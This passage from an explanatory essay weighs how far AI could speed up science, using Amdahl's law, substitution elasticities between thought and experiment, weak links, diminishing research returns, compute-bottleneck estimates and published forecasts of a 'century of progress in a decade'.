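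But a proof of P = NP might not yield a usable method. It could describe one that helps only on inputs too large to write down, as is the case for the version of OpenAI's 3-SAT method with the best bound.

The proof could also show that a fast method exists without revealing it. This happened with the problem of deciding whether a network can be placed in space so that none of its loops is knotted. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a finite list of forbidden patterns settles the question, and that a computer can check for each pattern in about n³ steps. But their proof doesn't provide the list, and nobody can write the program because the list is still incomplete.

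For NP-complete problems, theorists already have a program that would find solutions in polynomial time if P = NP. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to run all possible programs at once and check every answer they produce. Each program gets a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of its length. If one of them finds solutions quickly, Levin's method finds them too, slower only by a constant factor. For a program 1,000 bits long, that factor is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹. A proof that P = NP might therefore only confirm that Levin's method runs in polynomial time, and scientists would still need to find the fast program itself.

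## If some steps stay slow, how much faster can science as a whole become?

Most scientists, unlike mathematicians, cannot work without experiments. If people or machines thought much faster, the steps that stayed slow would take up a larger share of every project. The speedup for science as a whole would depend on how long those steps take and whether thought can replace some of them.

### Amdahl's law

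In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, and that the rest soon takes up most of the running time. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose thought takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast. That share shrinks to p/s, while the remaining share, 1 − p, stays as it was. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

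speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Take an imaginary project of 12 years, with 4 years of thought and 8 years of tests:

| Change | Thought (years) | Tests (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Thought ten times as fast | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.43 |
| Instant thought | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Half as much testing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
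| Instant thought and half as much testing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Making thought ten times as fast brings nearly all the benefit of making it instant. Halving the tests helps as much as eliminating the thinking time, and it helps more once thought is instant, because the tests then take up all of the project's time.

The law's limit of 1.5 holds only if better thinking leaves the amount of testing unchanged, but a better scientist may need fewer tests. If careful thought eliminates four years of uninformative experiments, the speed-up is 3, and all of it comes from intelligence.

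### One project or many

Amdahl's law gives the time to finish one project, not the number that scientists can finish each year. Suppose 1,200 of these 12-year projects are under way, with evenly spread starting dates, so 100 finish every year. With instant thought, each takes 8 years, and 150 finish every year. If AI also allowed scientists to run ten times as many projects at once, 1,500 would eventually finish every year. That is 15 times the original output, although each project would still take 8 years, and the additional ones would produce no results until 8 years after they started.

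The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point against Amdahl in 1988. He observed that people who get a bigger computer usually take on bigger problems instead of just running the old ones faster.

Projects cannot run at the same time if each depends on the one before. If a treatment requires three such projects in a row, instant thought reduces the wait from 36 years to 24. The number of projects that can run at once is also limited, because each needs laboratory space, equipment and often patients.

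### When thought can replace experiments

Economists would treat thought and experiments as two inputs to research and ask how easily one can replace the other. The usual tool is a production function, a formula for the output that given amounts of the inputs produce. The version with constant elasticity of substitution is

R = [a·Tʳ + (1 − a)·Eʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is the amount of research, T the amount of thought and E the amount of experiment, all relative to today's levels, and a is thought's share of today's costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thought and experiment can replace each other. If thought becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, researchers who minimize their costs will use about σ% more thought per experiment. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = Tᵃ·E^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

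The next table shows how much research increases if thought makes up a third of the costs and the amount of experiment stays the same:

| σ | 10 times the thought | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 15 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 3.0 | 126 | about 112,000 | none |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, because r is −1 and the formula has the same form as the one for the 12-year project. There is a ceiling whenever the value is below 1, but not at 1 or above.

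With ten times the thought (first column), the largest gain is less than three times the smallest, but with a million times the thought (third column), it is about 100,000 times the smallest. Past changes in the amount of thinking were modest, so they are weak evidence of what an enormous increase would do. σ may also change as scientists cut experiments, because they may find good replacements for the first few but none for the last few.

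### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks that slow steps will hold back the economic effects of AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls these steps "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Desktop computers today have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test.

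In the production function, weak links mean that σ is below 1. If software makes up 2% of an economy's output and σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software would raise output by only about 2%.

Weak links also delay the gains. By Amdahl's law, a team whose machines instantly do half of its work finishes twice as fast. At 90% it finishes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the benefit therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, though he considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will eventually raise US growth above the 2% a year of the past 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the delay.

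Jones bases this partly on history. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at particular tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation moves tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, this shift accounts for about half of past economic growth. Yet the growth rate stayed steady while tasks were being automated.

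Their model gives very different forecasts depending on how quickly machines learn the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a forecast in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. How much weak links slow growth therefore depends partly on how long they last.

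Some weak links in science should last longer than others. A good enough AI could take over choosing which hypothesis to test, because that is a kind of thinking. But an 18-month drug trial remains a weak link until someone finds a substitute for it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even without slow experiments, more research effort doesn't produce proportionally more progress. In the 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues compared the number of researchers with the progress made in several fields. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole, where research effort had multiplied since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth. Growth of 1% is a bigger absolute improvement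 in an advanced economy than in a poor one, so researchers need not have become worse at their jobs. But keeping growth at 1% requires continually adding researchers.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the consequences of advanced AI, use these estimates to forecast its effect on technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take the growth rate of technology to be proportional to

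S^0.75 / A^2.4

where S is research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, so that a hundred times as many of them make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent 2.4 reflects the rising difficulty. Each time technology doubles, the same effort produces growth only about a fifth as fast, and keeping growth steady takes nine times the effort.

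Suppose research effort suddenly grew tenfold, then continued growing at its usual 4% a year. Technology would at first improve 5.6 times as fast as before, then slow towards its old growth rate of 1.25% a year as ideas became harder to find. It would eventually reach about twice the level it would otherwise have reached, a lead of almost 60 years. A single leap in intelligence would therefore bring a large but limited gain. To keep progress ten times as fast, research effort would have to keep growing ten times as fast, at about 40% a year.

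### AI research as a test case

AI research is one of the few fields with any direct evidence on whether thought can replace experiments. Its experiments are computations, such as training a small model to test an idea, so researchers can measure them in the same units at every company. Even if AI systems did all the thinking, a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold the field back.

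*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between computing and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, the two must be good substitutes. On this reasoning, σ is about 2.58, high enough for thought to make up for a lack of computing.

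A second version of the calculation gives the opposite answer. It counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, rather than the raw amount of computing. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. In this version, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

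The data are too weak to show which version is right. That depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, from one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. A later estimate is that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

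If σ is below 1, better AI cannot set off an explosion in AI research on a fixed amount of hardware unless ideas also become easier to find, and the record in other fields suggests they become harder to find. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI work from the same computers, while greater capability shrinks the set of human-only tasks. If σ is below 1, the human-only tasks eventually limit what efficiency alone can achieve, and greater capability raises that limit. The paper leaves out shortages of computing for experiments, so it doesn't cover the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried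 to measure.

### Not yet self-sustaining

Faster progress in AI is not necessarily self-reinforcing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how much each AI improvement helps produce the next with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Progress is self-reinforcing only when the first effect is larger. In the paper's simplest model, raising researchers' productivity by other means speeds everything up without changing which effect is larger.

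Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI research is to that point. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training hardware. To measure ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

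- **The return to research.** Research effort has roughly tripled each year, and so has the efficiency of AI training methods, so this number is about 1.
- **The effect of better methods on ability.** This is about 6.5 on the scale they use.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is the increase in research effort that one more point on the index brings, and hardly anyone has measured it.

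The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The last number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the staff would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

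The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because staff time is only one input to research. Both errors would put the true figure further below the threshold. But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which the efficiency of AI methods improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and keeping the other figures unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough.

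The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was growing. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had increased a hundredfold in six months. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two members of the team for METR, the research organisation where both work, calls their calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is therefore reasonable to conclude "not yet" from the evidence, although the support for that conclusion is weak.

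An acceleration could also begin and then stall. If training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for most of the cost, as in Amdahl's law. Some processes have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not carry over to the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is more likely in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. They can imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

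### What published papers show

If AI were already speeding up science outside the AI companies, published papers might show signs of it. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) collected more than five million papers on AI from 2000 to 2024, and more than 200,000 whose acknowledgements mention a supercomputer or high-performance computing. They counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused.

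Papers had about a 5% chance of being novel if they used neither AI nor supercomputing, 7–8% if they used one, and 16% if they used both. If the two effects added up, the chance with both would have been around 10%. Papers that used both were also cited more. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 5% of them were among the most cited 1% of papers in the field.

This suggests that AI and supercomputing are more useful together than apart, but it doesn't show that they caused the novelty. Rich universities and strong research groups have better access to both, and their papers would probably have been more original anyway. Bianchini and colleagues adjusted for the authors' institutions and earlier citations, but could not adjust for how good the idea was before the computing began. Supercomputing centres often choose among competing proposals, so they tend to give computing time to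 projects that already look promising. A team may also need a supercomputer because its question is original.

The measure of novelty may favour such papers too. People who build an AI system usually give it a name, and its users repeat that name. Bianchini and colleagues found similar results with other measures of novelty and without computer science, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

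A supercomputing centre could get better evidence by choosing at random among proposals that its reviewers rated equally, then comparing what the winning and losing teams published. This would show only how much the winning teams benefited, not how much faster science would move if every team had access, since laboratories and patients might still be just as scarce.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the best-known quantitative case for a very large acceleration. They argue that a century's worth of technological progress within ten years is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down. The ten years begin soon after AI systems can collectively do as much research thinking as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades. Amodei's forecast for biology is similar.

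A century of progress in a decade means growing ten times as fast for ten years. By the formula above, research effort must increase about 600-fold over the decade. It must first become about 21 times as large to raise growth to ten times its usual rate, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade, to keep growth at that rate as ideas become harder to find.

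MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. On the trends of early 2025, they estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, about tenfold from more efficient models and 2.5-fold from more hardware. Their conservative scenario assumes that after AI has caught up with people, this amount grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (They write ten billion-fold in one place, but their table gives ten million.) If research required only thought, this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

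They then allow for laboratories, equipment and manual work by giving thought a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research and development spending, and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the necessary increase in thinking rises from about 600-fold to 10,000-fold, still far less than ten million-fold.

Like Amodei, they expect physical limits to matter less as AI finds substitutes for slow experiments. AI systems could also do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the best possible experiments. Scarce equipment would become so valuable that people would build more of it, later with the help of robots.

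The calculation depends heavily on how the two kinds of input combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which σ is exactly 1, so enough thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. The table keeps their other figures, with thought growing fivefold a year and physical inputs fixed, and changes only σ:

| σ | Years of normal progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 18 |
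| 0.7 | about 35 |
| 0.9 | about 110 |
| 1 | about 170 |

A σ of 0.9 is just enough for the century, and 0.7 gives only about a third of it. Even in AI research, Whitfill and Wu could not tell whether σ was above 2 or close to zero, so nobody can be confident that it is at least 0.9 in science as a whole.

More laboratories would help if σ is low. With σ at 0.5, making a century of progress in a decade would require about 75 times today's physical research capacity, averaged over the ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such growth is possible. They expect industrial output to double every few years, or even every few months, as robots build factories and more robots, though that depends on further forecasts about robotics.

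But extra laboratories don't shorten experiments that have to follow one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this problem in a note they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose AI researchers first do all the work they can do in parallel, so that adding more of them helps less and less. In one version of this model, ten million times the effort makes technology grow about 13 times as fast as today. That is still above the target of ten, but the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that when this is included, the case "no longer seems clear".

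Ten million times the computing may also be worth less than ten million times the researchers. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as people put more AI agents on a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated. The exponent 0.75 already allows for some duplication, but economists estimated it from human research, where the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the exponent could be too low for AI, because some of the apparent duplication among people may come from hiring less able researchers as the profession grew, and copies of an AI don't get worse as their number increases.

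MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also depends on measuring progress as an average over all fields, so that very fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for none at all in medicine or particle physics. This answers the objection that some experiments will stay slow, but it assumes that the fast fields do not need much from the slow ones. Computational biology, for example, would slow down if its researchers ran out of measurements to learn from.

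Averages can also mislead when a field's products become very cheap. Farming became so productive that it shrank to less than 1% of the US economy, so further improvements add little to overall growth. Something similar could happen to software and theory if AI made them almost free. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the average rate at any one moment does not simply add up to total progress over time. A century of progress by their measure could therefore lack much of what people valued in the last century's progress, which included penicillin and the contraceptive pill as well as the computer.
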